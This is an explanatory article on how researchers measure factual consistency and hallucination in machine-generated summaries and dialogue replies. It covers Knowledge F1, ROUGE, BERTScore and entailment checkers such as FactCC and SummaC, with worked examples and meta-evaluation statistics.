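# Measuring factual consistency and hallucination in generated dialogue and summaries

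## Factual consistency, hallucination and how a metric is tested

In research on text generation, hallucination is content in a machine-written text that the source contradicts or does not support. The source is the document that a system summarises, or the passage of knowledge that a dialogue system receives before it replies. An output is factually consistent when its source supports everything factual in it. Fluency does not show whether a sentence is consistent with its source, so researchers have built metrics, which automatically score an output's consistency.

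*TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of such metrics, gives two examples. In the first, a news item reported that Phyllis Schlafly, a leading American conservative, had died aged 92, but the machine-generated summary read "Us conservative activist phyllis schlafly has died at the age of 87." In the second, a dialogue system was given a passage that credits the skateboarder Rodney Mullen with inventing the kickflip, originally called the "magic flip". Its reply got the original name right but added that the trick dated from the 60's, although the passage contains no date. Both outputs are short and on topic, and a reader without the source would have little reason to doubt them.

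### Support from a source, and truth

Honovich and colleagues count a text as consistent if all the factual information in it agrees with the factual information in the source. They ignore opinions and chit-chat, so the "I remember" that opened the kickflip reply is not an error. Many papers call the same property faithfulness. Factuality is truth about the world, regardless of what the source contains. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* that some authors treat the source itself as the "fact", which makes factuality and faithfulness the same. They distinguish the two, as does most later work.

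Attribution is the relation between a statement and an identified source that supports all of it. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) call a statement *s* attributable to a source *P* if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to P, s". Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers "he was 25 years old". An annotator first uses the conversation to expand the answer into a full statement, that Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out. This statement is attributable to a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) but not his age, so support can involve inference. Rashkin and colleagues leave the question of whether the source itself is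 correct to other measures.

An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as Schlafly's age does, while an extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts, like the decade of the kickflip. The distinction is less clear than these definitions suggest. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, give an example in which the source reports an earthquake north of Lucca and the summary describes one in central Italy that killed at least seven people. They class "central" as intrinsic and the deaths as extrinsic. But according to the report, there were no immediate reports of injuries, so a strict reader could call the deaths a contradiction as well.

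An earlier paper, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), defines the two kinds differently. It calls a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material from the document and extrinsic if it brings in material from outside. In one example, a model summarised an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London with the phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The paper calls this intrinsic because Khan and the mayoralty both appear in the article and the model mixed them up. But nothing the paper reports from the article rules out that Khan once held the office, so the phrase is extrinsic if an intrinsic hallucination must contradict the source. Counts of the two kinds from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

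The same article shows how a true statement can be inconsistent with its source. The article doesn't give the year of the election, but one model's summary and the BBC journalist's own summary both put it in 2016. The year is correct, but it is still an extrinsic hallucination because readers couldn't learn it from the article. Conversely, a summary that repeats a mistake in the document is consistent but false.

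Researchers disagree about whether a metric should penalize a summary for adding a fact that is true but not supported by the source, such as the correct year. Maynez and colleagues accept true additions because background knowledge can improve a summary, as it does a good sports report. Honovich and colleagues count them as errors because deciding what is true in the world at large depends on the knowledge, values and beliefs of whoever decides. This strict rule penalized few true additions by the systems of 2020, because over 90% of unsupported additions were wrong when Maynez and colleagues had annotators check them against Wikipedia and Google. But pretrained models already had the highest share of true additions, and the strict rule will penalize more true statements as that share grows.

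### How far the two standards diverge

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured the gap between faithfulness and factual correctness on open-domain question answering, where a benchmark supplies each question with a short reference answer. Under the faithfulness standard, an answer is hallucinated if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under the factual-correctness standard, it is hallucinated only if the reference contradicts one of its claims, or if a specific, checkable claim is false. For example, suppose the question is what colour the sky is on a clear day, and the reference is "Blue". The answer "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" fails the faithfulness standard but passes the factual-correctness standard. If the question is the capital of France, "Paris, founded in 1887" fails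 both.

The study had three small open-weight models each answer 300 questions from three public datasets (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA), producing 900 answers. A human annotator labelled every answer for factual correctness, consulting outside sources where the reference did not settle a claim, and found 401 hallucinated and 499 not. Three types of automatic labeller then assessed the same answers: similarity metrics, which score how closely an answer resembles the reference; language-model judges; and a natural language inference (NLI) model. A language-model judge is a general language model prompted to decide whether an output is supported. Each judge was run once with a faithfulness prompt and once with a factual-correctness prompt. An NLI model predicts entailment, which is whether a reader who accepts one text (the premise) would conclude that another (the hypothesis) follows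 from it. Used this way, it is a checker, a model trained to decide whether a source supports a given text. The counts below, for three of the seven judges and the NLI model, are totals across the three answering models.

| Labeller | Standard | Acceptable answers flagged (of 499) | Hallucinated answers missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | faithfulness | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | factual correctness | 76 | 47 |
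| GPT-5-mini | faithfulness | 255 | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini | factual correctness | 58 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | faithfulness | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | factual correctness | 54 | 58 |
| NLI model | faithfulness | 468 | 6 |

Changing the standard alone changed about 300 of GPT-5.4's labels on acceptable answers. True elaborations account for much of this. When Valjakka and colleagues cut the elaborations out of answers and ran the faithfulness prompt again, the share of acceptable answers flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Claude Opus 4.7's labels hardly changed between prompts, even though the faithfulness prompt forbids outside knowledge. The study does not explain why, but the result means that two strong judges can apply different standards when given the same instruction.

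The 381 flags are errors only if the benchmark is meant to measure truth. Nobody collected human labels under the faithfulness standard, so the study cannot show how well GPT-5.4 applied it. A reference of one or two words also supports almost nothing beyond itself. A full news article supports far more, so the gap between truth and faithfulness is probably narrower for summaries.

### Three collections of text

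Most of the evidence on metrics comes from two sets of news summaries and one set of conversations. CNN/DailyMail pairs news articles with reference summaries that its makers assembled from the articles' bullet-point highlights (described in *XL-Sum*, 2021). *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, which pairs 226,711 BBC articles with the single sentence that prefaces each. *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) contains 22,311 conversations in which one speaker can read Wikipedia passages that the other cannot see.

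About 17% of the words in CNN and DailyMail reference summaries are absent from the article, compared with 36% in XSum. The CNN and DailyMail summaries are therefore closer to extractive, which means copying the source's wording, while XSum's are abstractive, which means putting the content in new words. XSum's summaries also contain facts that the rest of the article lacks. Maynez and colleagues studied a sample of 500 XSum articles and found hallucinations in 76.9% of the journalists' own summaries, about the same as for the four systems (73.1% to 79.3%). *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (2021) reports a similar problem in the conversations, where many human replies mix the evidence with opinion and personal knowledge. A model that imitates these summaries and replies well will also add unsupported details.

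### Testing a metric against people

Meta-evaluation is the testing of a metric against human labels. The traditional form works at the level of systems. Researchers run several summarisation systems on the same documents, average the metric's scores and the human ratings for each system, and correlate the two lists of averages. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, use Kendall's tau, which without ties is

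$$\tau = \frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs of systems that the metric and the humans put in the same order, and $Q$ the number that they put in opposite orders.

A metric can get a high tau from easy pairs, because the systems in such tests vary widely in quality and almost any metric can rank a good system above a poor one. Deutsch and colleagues therefore looked only at pairs of systems with close scores on ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written reference. For systems less than 0.5 points apart on the single-word version of ROUGE, the correlation with human rankings was close to zero. Recent papers reported an average improvement of 0.5 points on CNN/DailyMail. The human ratings were of a summary's content, not its consistency, but easy pairs cause the same problem when testing consistency metrics.

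A more basic difficulty for detecting hallucinations is that averages do not show which outputs are wrong. A metric could rank a system with 10% inconsistent summaries above one with 30% and still flag the wrong summaries in both. Correlation over single summaries comes closer to what a user needs. Maynez and colleagues computed Spearman's coefficient, a correlation of ranks, between metric scores and human faithfulness labels. It was 0.197 for ROUGE on single words and 0.431 for an entailment model. Word overlap does badly because sentences with opposite meanings can share nearly all their words, as in Huang and colleagues' example of "I am having vacation in Hawaii" and "I am not having vacation in Hawaii". But even a correlation of 0.431 does not show how many bad summaries a filter would catch.

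Honovich and colleagues test metrics on yes-or-no decisions about single outputs. Many metrics score sentences, questions or claims separately, then use an aggregation rule to combine the scores into one. If a summary's three sentences score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the mean is 0.63 and the minimum is 0.1, so the mean can hide a false sentence.

Suppose a metric scores five outputs. The three consistent ones get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the two inconsistent ones get 0.7 and 0.3. To classify outputs with these scores, someone has to pick a threshold and flag every output below it as inconsistent.

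| Threshold | Inconsistent outputs flagged | Consistent outputs flagged | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 4/5 | 75% |
| 0.50 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 3/5 | 58% |
| 0.75 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 4/5 | 83% |

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that the metric classifies correctly. Balanced accuracy averages the share of consistent outputs classified correctly and the share of inconsistent outputs classified correctly, which at a threshold of 0.5 gives (2/3 + 1/2)/2, or about 58%. The two measures differ greatly when one class dominates. In two of the summary datasets that *TRUE* collects, 81.6% and 10.2% of the outputs are consistent. A useless metric that labels every output consistent would have an accuracy of 81.6% on the first and 10.2% on the second, but a balanced accuracy of 50% on both.

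The ROC curve avoids the choice of a threshold by plotting the share of inconsistent outputs flagged against the share of consistent outputs flagged, for every possible threshold. In the example, the curve is at height 1/2 until the horizontal axis reaches 1/3, and at height 1 from there on, so the area under it is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 5/6. This area, the ROC AUC, equals the probability that a random consistent output scores above a random inconsistent one. Five of the six possible pairs in the example are in the right order, and the exception is the consistent output that scores 0.4 paired with the inconsistent one that scores 0.7. Random scores would give an area of 0.5.

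AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave the AUC at 5/6, but a filter at 0.5 would then flag all five outputs and its balanced accuracy would drop to 50%. A good AUC therefore shows that a workable threshold may exist for that dataset, but not what it is or whether it will suit another dataset.

All these figures take the human labels as correct, which makes inter-annotator agreement, the extent to which independent annotators give the same label, part of any test. Raw agreement flatters. If two annotators each call 95% of outputs consistent, at random, they will agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

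$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, so the two random annotators get a kappa of 0. In the question-answering study, a second annotator relabelled 300 of the answers and matched the first on 271, or 90.3%. Valjakka and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81, which implies that the two annotators would have agreed on about half of the answers by chance. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels and graded scales.

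Disagreement between people limits what a test can establish. If careful annotators disagree on one output in ten, a metric that disagrees with one annotator equally often may be no worse than a second annotator. Annotators' instructions also differ between studies, which Huang and colleagues give as one reason correlations are hard to compare across papers. High agreement does not prove that the labels measure the right property. Annotators who all follow the faithfulness standard would agree that the cerulean answer is a hallucination, but their labels would be wrong for a benchmark that measures truth.

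## Word overlap with the source: Knowledge F1 in retrieval-augmented chatbots

*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) opens with a made-up biography from GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter language model. The prompt was "Tell me about Kyunghyun Cho," who is a machine-learning professor at New York University. The output described him as a Korean former Go champion who worked at Google/DeepMind, and credited him with chairing conferences, contributing to inventions and winning prizes. Cho pointed out the false statements to the researchers.

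The researchers, at Facebook AI Research, tested whether a chatbot makes up less when it can look things up. Their main baseline was BART-Large, a text-generation model with 400 million parameters that replies using only the conversation. The retrieval-augmented versions first search 21 million Wikipedia passages of about 100 words each. A retriever turns the conversation and every passage into vectors, picks the passages whose vectors have the highest dot product with the conversation's, and passes them to BART along with the conversation.

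The versions differ in how they combine the passages. Let $x$ be the conversation, $z_i$ a retrieved passage and $y^l$ the $l$-th word of the reply. RAG-Sequence scores a whole reply against each passage separately and then adds up the results, while RAG-Token adds up over the passages again at every word:

$$p_{\text{Seq}}(y|x) \approx \sum_i p(z_i|x) \prod_l p(y^l|x, z_i, y^{<l})$$

$$p_{\text{Token}}(y|x) \approx \prod_l \sum_i p(z_i|x)\, p(y^l|x, z_i, y^{<l})$$

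RAG-Token can therefore take a name from one passage and a date from another. FiD-RAG encodes each passage separately, but the part of the model that writes the reply can draw on all of them at once.

### Why overlap with a human reply was not enough

The usual automatic score for such chatbots was F1, which compares the words of a reply with those of the reply a person gave at the same point. Precision is the share of the model's words that also occur in the comparison text, and recall is the share of the comparison text's words that also occur in the model's reply. F1 is their harmonic mean. If the two texts have $a$ and $b$ words and share $m$ of them, counting repeats, then

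$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{a+b}$$

In one sample conversation, a speaker asks for the other's favourite Elvis Presley song, and the person answers "Hounddog", adding that a grandfather had heard Elvis sing it in Memphis. BART without retrieval chose "Love Me Do", a Beatles song, and dated it to 1999. FiD-RAG chose "Heartbreak Hotel" and correctly dated it to 1956. BART's reply shares "I", "my" and "in" with the human one and gets an F1 of about 0.19, while FiD-RAG's shares only "I" and "in" and gets about 0.12. A question about favourite songs has many good answers, but F1 gives no credit for a correct one that the person didn't choose.

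Shuster and colleagues kept the formula but changed the comparison text. Knowledge F1 measures overlap with the knowledge the human speaker used when writing the reply, which *Wizard of Wikipedia* recorded for each turn. Shuster and colleagues present the metric as new, but *KCTS* (2023), a paper on reducing hallucination during generation, credits it to work from 2019. Knowledge F1 requires no judgment of meaning and takes very little computation. The source "Madonna was born in Michigan in 1958" and two replies illustrate its weakness.

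| Reply | Words shared | Precision | Recall | Knowledge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madonna was born in Michigan in 1985 | 6 | 6/7 | 6/7 | 6/7 |
| That singer comes from Michigan | 1 | 1/5 | 1/7 | 1/6 |

The first reply is false, and the second is supported if the conversation makes clear who "that singer" is. Any threshold low enough to accept the supported reply also accepts the false one. The wrong year lowers the score no more than a wrong "the" would, while the paraphrase loses credit for every word that differs from the source.

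Rare F1, the study's other new metric, ignores common words and counts only those in the lower half of the cumulative frequency distribution of all the human messages in the dataset. It again compares the chatbot's reply with the human reply, so it works for datasets without recorded knowledge but measures consistency with a source only indirectly. Suppose the human reply had repeated the Madonna sentence word for word and only the names and years were rare. The false reply would then share two of its three rare words and score 2/3, which is still higher than the supported reply's 1/2, though the gap is much smaller.

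### What the automatic scores measured

The scores below are percentages for validation conversations on topics that also occur in the training data. The retrieval row shows RAG-Token with five passages. In the last row, BART received the recorded knowledge directly.

| Reply | F1 | Knowledge F1 | Rare F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human reply itself | 100 | 35.9 | 100 |
| The recorded knowledge, copied out | 35.9 | 100 | 39.5 |
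| BART-Large, no retrieval | 21.0 | 17.7 | 14.8 |
| BART-Large with retrieval | 22.5 | 26.0 | 17.8 |
| BART-Large given the knowledge | 39.1 | 61.2 | 40.1 |

Retrieval raised F1 by only 1.5 points but Knowledge F1 by 8.3, which Shuster and colleagues take as confirmation that the models use what they retrieve. That is a fair reading of the middle rows, but the other rows show why a higher score doesn't always mean a better reply. People who had the source in front of them scored 35.9, well below BART's 61.2, and a chatbot could score 100 by copying the source word for word. To catch such copying, *KCTS* also reports a measure based on how many character edits separate the reply from the source.

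The scale also differs between datasets, so a Knowledge F1 of 10 would be excellent on CMU_DoG but poor on the other dataset. CMU_DoG is a collection of 4,112 conversations about films. Its human replies score 5.21, while BART without retrieval scores 6.6, even though the people had the source and the model did not. BART with the recorded passage reached only 8.6. The source in CMU_DoG is a whole paragraph, which limits the recall of any short reply.

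Shuster and colleagues also compared generators of different sizes, each with retrieval. When they replaced a 400-million-parameter version of the chatbot BlenderBot with a 3-billion-parameter version, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the human reply, improved from 9.2 to 8.2. F1 stayed at 21.1, but Knowledge F1 fell from 23.2 to 20.2. They suggest that the larger model relies on its conversational fluency at the expense of the retrieved text. This is plausible, but they collected no human ratings of these two models.

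### What the annotators found

Researchers in the laboratory judged 100 replies from each of nine systems, all from conversations on topics absent from training. They saw the conversation, the human reply, the knowledge that reply was based on, and the retrieved passage that shared the most words with the model's reply. They then judged whether the model's reply made sense, whether it was engaging, whether it contained some correct knowledge, and whether some of it was factually incorrect or a mixture of ideas. The hallucination rate is the share of replies judged to have this last fault.

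BART without retrieval hallucinated in 68.2% of its replies, compared with 7.9% to 21.5% for the eight retrieval systems. Yet annotators found 85.5% of BART's replies engaging, the highest share for any system, and said 81.8% made sense, about the middle of the range. These two ratings were therefore little help in judging whether a reply was true.

The table shows the retrieval systems' ratings alongside their automatic scores, which come from validation conversations on similarly unfamiliar topics. In systems marked "Re-ranked", a second model reorders the retrieved passages. The two RAG-Turn systems search separately for different turns of the conversation.

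| System | Passages | F1 | Knowledge F1 | Hallucination | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 20.3 | 24.6 | 9.6% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 21.7 | 22.7 | 17.0% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.7 | 21.1 | 21.5% | 81.9% |
| RAG-Token, re-ranked | 5 | 22.6 | 24.4 | 20.9% | 77.9% |
| RAG-Turn, Doc-Then-Turn | 5 | 21.1 | 24.3 | 15.6% | 73.0% |
| RAG-Turn, Doc-Only | 5 | 22.0 | 23.3 | 21.0% | 85.0% |
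| FiD-RAG | 5 | 22.0 | 25.5 | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 22.7 | 22.3 | 19.8% | 81.4% |

The rows with 25 passages are the strongest evidence for Knowledge F1. When FiD-RAG was given 25 passages instead of five, it improved on the standard measures, with better perplexity and a rise in F1 from 22.0 to 22.7. But its Knowledge F1 fell from 25.5 to 22.3, and its hallucination rate rose from 7.9% to 19.8%. The pattern is weaker for RAG-Token. Its F1 was unchanged on unfamiliar topics and rose by 0.1 on familiar ones, and with 100 replies per system, its increase in hallucination from 17.0% to 21.5% could easily be chance. Shuster and colleagues attribute the effect to designs that combine information across passages, since more passages mean more facts to mix up. Consistent with that explanation, RAG-Sequence, which keeps the passages apart, lost only 0.3 points of Knowledge F1 when it went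 from five to 25, though nobody rated its 25-passage replies for hallucination.

Across the nine systems, Knowledge F1 had a Pearson correlation of −0.95 with the hallucination rate, compared with −0.55 for ordinary F1. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the relationship between two sets of numbers is to a straight line. Shuster and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers also report Knowledge F1 and Rare F1.

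Much of that −0.95 correlation comes from BART without retrieval, which has by far the lowest Knowledge F1 and by far the highest hallucination rate. The published scores of the other eight systems give a correlation of about −0.7 to −0.8, depending on which of two published scores for FiD-RAG is used. That is still substantial for eight systems, but systems with similar Knowledge F1 can have very different hallucination rates. RAG-Sequence, the re-ranked RAG-Token and RAG-Turn Doc-Then-Turn all have a Knowledge F1 between 24.3 and 24.6, but their hallucination rates are 9.6%, 20.9% and 15.6%, respectively.

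The ratings also have limits. The paper gives no figure for agreement between annotators, who worked in the same laboratory as the systems' designers. The annotators may have been able to tell which replies came from BART, because it retrieves nothing and its replies therefore had no accompanying passage. They were also asked about hallucination in terms of whether a reply was true, whereas Knowledge F1 compares a reply with a source. In a sample conversation, FiD-RAG called the footballer Thierry Henry the current manager of Monaco. This was correct when the researchers copied Wikipedia but out of date when the paper appeared, and they did not count it as an error.

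### Single replies

The −0.95 figure compares averages for whole systems. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2023) tested Knowledge F1 on single answers to factual questions. They gave four language models a question and a passage that contained the answer. Graduate students then marked each of 544 answers as fully, partly or not at all supported by the passage, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.71. The study is much smaller than the BEGIN benchmark, which has 12,000 annotated dialogue turns, or the pooled datasets of *TRUE*. Knowledge F1 had a Spearman correlation of −0.10 with the human labels, so answers with higher scores tended to be slightly less well supported by the passage.

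Knowledge F1 penalizes short answers because it includes recall. A ten-word answer taken entirely from a 100-word passage has a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/10, which gives an F1 of 0.18. A 50-word answer that takes ten of its words from elsewhere scores 0.53. Adlakha and colleagues argue that the source must cover everything in the answer, but that the answer can leave out parts of the source. When they used precision alone, the correlation with human judgments rose to 0.50, close to the 0.55 of a GPT-4 judge and well above the 0.24 of a GPT-3.5 judge. The problem is probably milder in *Wizard of Wikipedia*, where the recorded knowledge is typically a single sentence.

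Precision alone still misranks the Madonna example, giving the false reply 6/7 and the supported one 1/5. In a similar real case from the study, GPT-3.5 was asked about dragonflies and gave a cruising speed of 10 to 15 miles per hour where the passage had 9.9, but otherwise kept close to the passage's wording. Adlakha and colleagues note that partly supported answers tended to follow the passage closely with small alterations. Only about 80 of the 544 answers were less than fully supported, so even the 0.50 is based on few errors.

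Dropping recall also rewards models for saying very little. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) argues that, with newer metrics that check claims one by one, a model that states a single safe fact and omits the rest gets a nearly perfect score. In its tests on motor-racing strategy and weather, where all the relevant facts were known, the ranking of models reversed when the score also required coverage of those facts.

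### ROUGE, BERTScore and present use

ROUGE can serve as a consistency score if it compares the generated text with the source instead of a human-written summary. Its two-word version does even worse on the Madonna example. The false reply scores 5/6 because five of its six word pairs appear in the source, while the supported reply shares none and scores 0.

BERTScore replaces exact matches with similarity of meaning. A language model called BERT gives each word a vector that depends on its context, and the metric matches every word with the most similar word in the other text. For a reply $r$ and a source $k$, precision is

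$$P_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{i \in r} \max_{j \in k} \cos(\mathbf{r}_i, \mathbf{k}_j)$$

The supported reply can now get some credit for "comes from", which resembles "born in". But 1985 also resembles 1958, since years occur in similar contexts, so the false reply's score is likely to drop only slightly. In the test by Adlakha and colleagues, BERTScore precision against the passage had a correlation of 0.23 with the human labels, less than half that of plain word precision. BERTScore F1 had no correlation with the labels.

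Knowledge F1 was still in regular use in 2023. *Improving Factual Consistency for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Systems via Knowledge Enhancement and Alignment* (2023) reported it alongside BERTScore, and *PICK* (2023) used it to choose among candidate replies, which makes it a poor measure of the replies chosen. It is unclear how many papers still report it by name, but closely related metrics appear in work from 2025 and 2026. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) uses BERTScore precision against the source as one measure of faithfulness. It also measures how much of a reply consists of word sequences shared with the source, but treats a high density of copied text as a sign that the model has not worked the knowledge in naturally, and counts it against the reply.

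Some composite scores also include overlap with the source. *MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark of 110 conversations in which a system answers from retrieved passages, takes the harmonic mean of three numbers: BERTScore precision against the passages, BERTScore recall against a reference answer, and a version of ROUGE against the same reference answer. *MTRAG* found that the first correlates well with human ratings of faithfulness, a better result than Adlakha and colleagues obtained. The composite is harder to interpret. Annotators rated the faithfulness of the reference answers at 3.8 out of 4, and that of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B at 3.5 each. The composite gave the reference answers 0.87 and the two models 0.46 and 0.49. This gap is far larger because, when the reference answers are scored, two of the three parts compare them with themselves.

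The official score in SemEval-2026 Task 8, a competition, combined this composite with two scores from language-model judges, again using a harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to the lowest number. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets et al., 2026) describes the winning system among the 26 teams that answered from supplied passages. It scored 0.64 on the overlap composite and 0.84 and 0.93 with the judges, for an overall score of 0.78. The team chose among answers from seven language models by having GPT-4o-mini score how well the passages supported each one.

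Judges are also replacing Knowledge F1 in the task Shuster and colleagues used it for. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) uses a Claude model to check replies on FaithDial, another benchmark of conversations with a supplied source. The judge's instructions allow a reply to paraphrase the source and refer to earlier turns, so they would permit "That singer comes from Michigan" but not the reply with the wrong year.

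## Entailment checkers: FactCC, SummaC, MiniCheck and FaithLens

NLI models seemed well suited to checking consistency because they predict whether one text follows from another, even when the two share few words. Given a premise and a hypothesis, an NLI model outputs probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutral. Neutral means that the premise neither supports the hypothesis nor rules it out. If the source is the premise and the summary is the hypothesis, the model should label an intrinsic hallucination as a contradiction and an extrinsic one as neutral.

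Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, used NLI models to choose among several candidate summaries of an article. Models trained on standard NLI datasets didn't perform well enough. Choosing by their scores could even increase the number of errors, as Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) note in *SummaC*.

A simpler test from the same work became a common benchmark. It pairs each of 373 source sentences from CNN/DailyMail with one consistent and one inconsistent summary sentence, and measures how often a metric scores the consistent one higher (described in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, 2020). In *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020), Goyal and Durrett report that a rule-based comparison of grammatical relations beat some NLI models on this test.

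Part of the problem was that NLI datasets consist mostly of sentence pairs, whereas a news article can run to dozens of sentences. *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (2020) reports that a model trained on MultiNLI, a standard NLI dataset, ranked sentence pairs reasonably well but not summaries of long texts. Researchers could either train a checker on whole documents or split the documents into pieces that an NLI model could handle.

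### FactCC: errors made by rule

*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced FactCC, a checker trained on whole documents. An off-the-shelf NLI model had reached only 52% accuracy at telling consistent summaries from inconsistent ones, where guessing gets 50%. No large set of labelled summary errors existed, so the researchers generated training examples automatically, using a program that edits article sentences by rule. Some edits keep the meaning, such as paraphrasing a sentence by translating it into another language and back. Others negate the sentence, swap a pronoun, or replace a name or number with a different one from the same article.

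Suppose an article says that Madonna was born in Michigan in 1958, and mentions New York and 1983 elsewhere. The rules could produce these training examples:

| Edit | Sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | Madonna was born in Michigan in 1958 | consistent |
| Paraphrase | Madonna's birthplace was Michigan, in 1958 | consistent |
| Negation | Madonna was not born in Michigan in 1958 | inconsistent |
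| Entity swap | Madonna was born in New York in 1958 | inconsistent |
| Number swap | Madonna was born in Michigan in 1983 | inconsistent |

The resulting checker, FactCC, is a version of BERT that reads an article and one summary sentence and outputs a label. Kryściński and colleagues also trained it to mark the part of the article that supports the sentence and the part of the sentence that is wrong. People who checked summaries found these marks useful. On summaries from real systems, FactCC reached a weighted accuracy of 72.88%, about 20 points above an NLI model based on BERT, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022).

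Rule-made errors differ from those that summarisers make. Every wrong name or number comes from the article, so the swaps resemble intrinsic hallucinations, and the training data contains no invented details like the decade in the kickflip reply. The sentences also stay close to the article's wording. A checker can therefore learn to look for one odd name or number in an otherwise matching sentence, which helps little when a summariser has condensed five paragraphs into one sentence in its own words. Huang and colleagues see the rules as a bottleneck because it is hard to write one for every type of error, and the 2022 survey adds that FactCC fails on highly abstractive summaries.

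Later tests fit this explanation. Laban and colleagues ran FactCC on several collections of labelled summaries. Its balanced accuracy was 75.9% on its own test set, which comes from CNN/DailyMail, but only 57.6% on the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated and 59.4% on FRANK, which includes summaries from both CNN/DailyMail and XSum.

### SummaC: one sentence at a time

Laban and colleagues kept the NLI model but split the document and summary into sentences. In their opening example, an NLI model given a whole four-sentence document and three-sentence summary assigned a 0.91 probability that the document entailed the summary, even though the last summary sentence had no support. When the model compared that sentence with each document sentence separately, the highest entailment score was 0.04.

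SummaC splits both texts into sentences and runs the NLI model on every pair. Let $E_{ij}$ be the probability that source sentence $i$ entails summary sentence $j$. The simpler version, SummaC-ZS (for "zero-shot", because it needs no further training), finds the best source sentence for each of the $N$ summary sentences and averages the results:

$$s_j = \max_i E_{ij}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j$$

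Take a source of three sentences and a summary of two:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Best score | 0.95 | 0.20 |

The mean of the best scores is (0.95 + 0.20)/2 = 0.575, so the summary passes a threshold of 0.5 even though nothing in the source supports its second sentence. With the minimum instead of the mean, the score is 0.20 and the summary fails. An unsupported sentence lowers the mean less in a longer summary. With four sentences at 0.95 and one at 0.20, the mean is 0.80.

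In tests by Laban and colleagues across six datasets, balanced accuracy was 72.1% with the mean sentence score and 68.8% with the minimum, even though one false sentence is enough to make a summary inconsistent. One likely reason is that the NLI model sometimes gives supported sentences low scores. If it did so for one supported sentence in ten, a fully supported summary of five sentences would have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of containing at least one low score and being rejected under the minimum. The result also depends on how annotators label a summary with a single unsupported sentence. Laban and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset using validation data, so the mean did not have to separate consistent from inconsistent summaries at 0.5.

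A second version, SummaC-Conv, relies less on one extreme score. For each summary sentence, it counts how many source sentences score between 0 and 0.02, how many between 0.02 and 0.04, and so on up to 1. A small layer turns these 50 counts into a score, and SummaC-Conv averages the scores over the summary. Laban and colleagues trained the layer on 10,000 of FactCC's rule-generated examples. SummaC-Conv reached 74.4%, compared with 69.4% for QuestEval, the best earlier method they tested, and 62.8% for FactCC.

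SummaC's experiments with pieces of different sizes make the case for splitting less clear. The table gives balanced accuracy for SummaC-ZS with the summary always split into sentences. The NLI model in the last column was also trained on VitaminC, a fact-verification dataset built around contrasting evidence.

| Source split into | MultiNLI only | MultiNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (whole article) | 57.4 | 73.1 |
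| Paragraphs | 65.2 | 72.6 |
| Pairs of sentences | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Single sentences | 70.3 | 72.1 |

The model trained on MultiNLI alone performed poorly unless the source was split, while the better-trained model did slightly better with the whole article. Laban and colleagues still recommend single sentences, but the last column suggests that better training data can provide much of the benefit of splitting.

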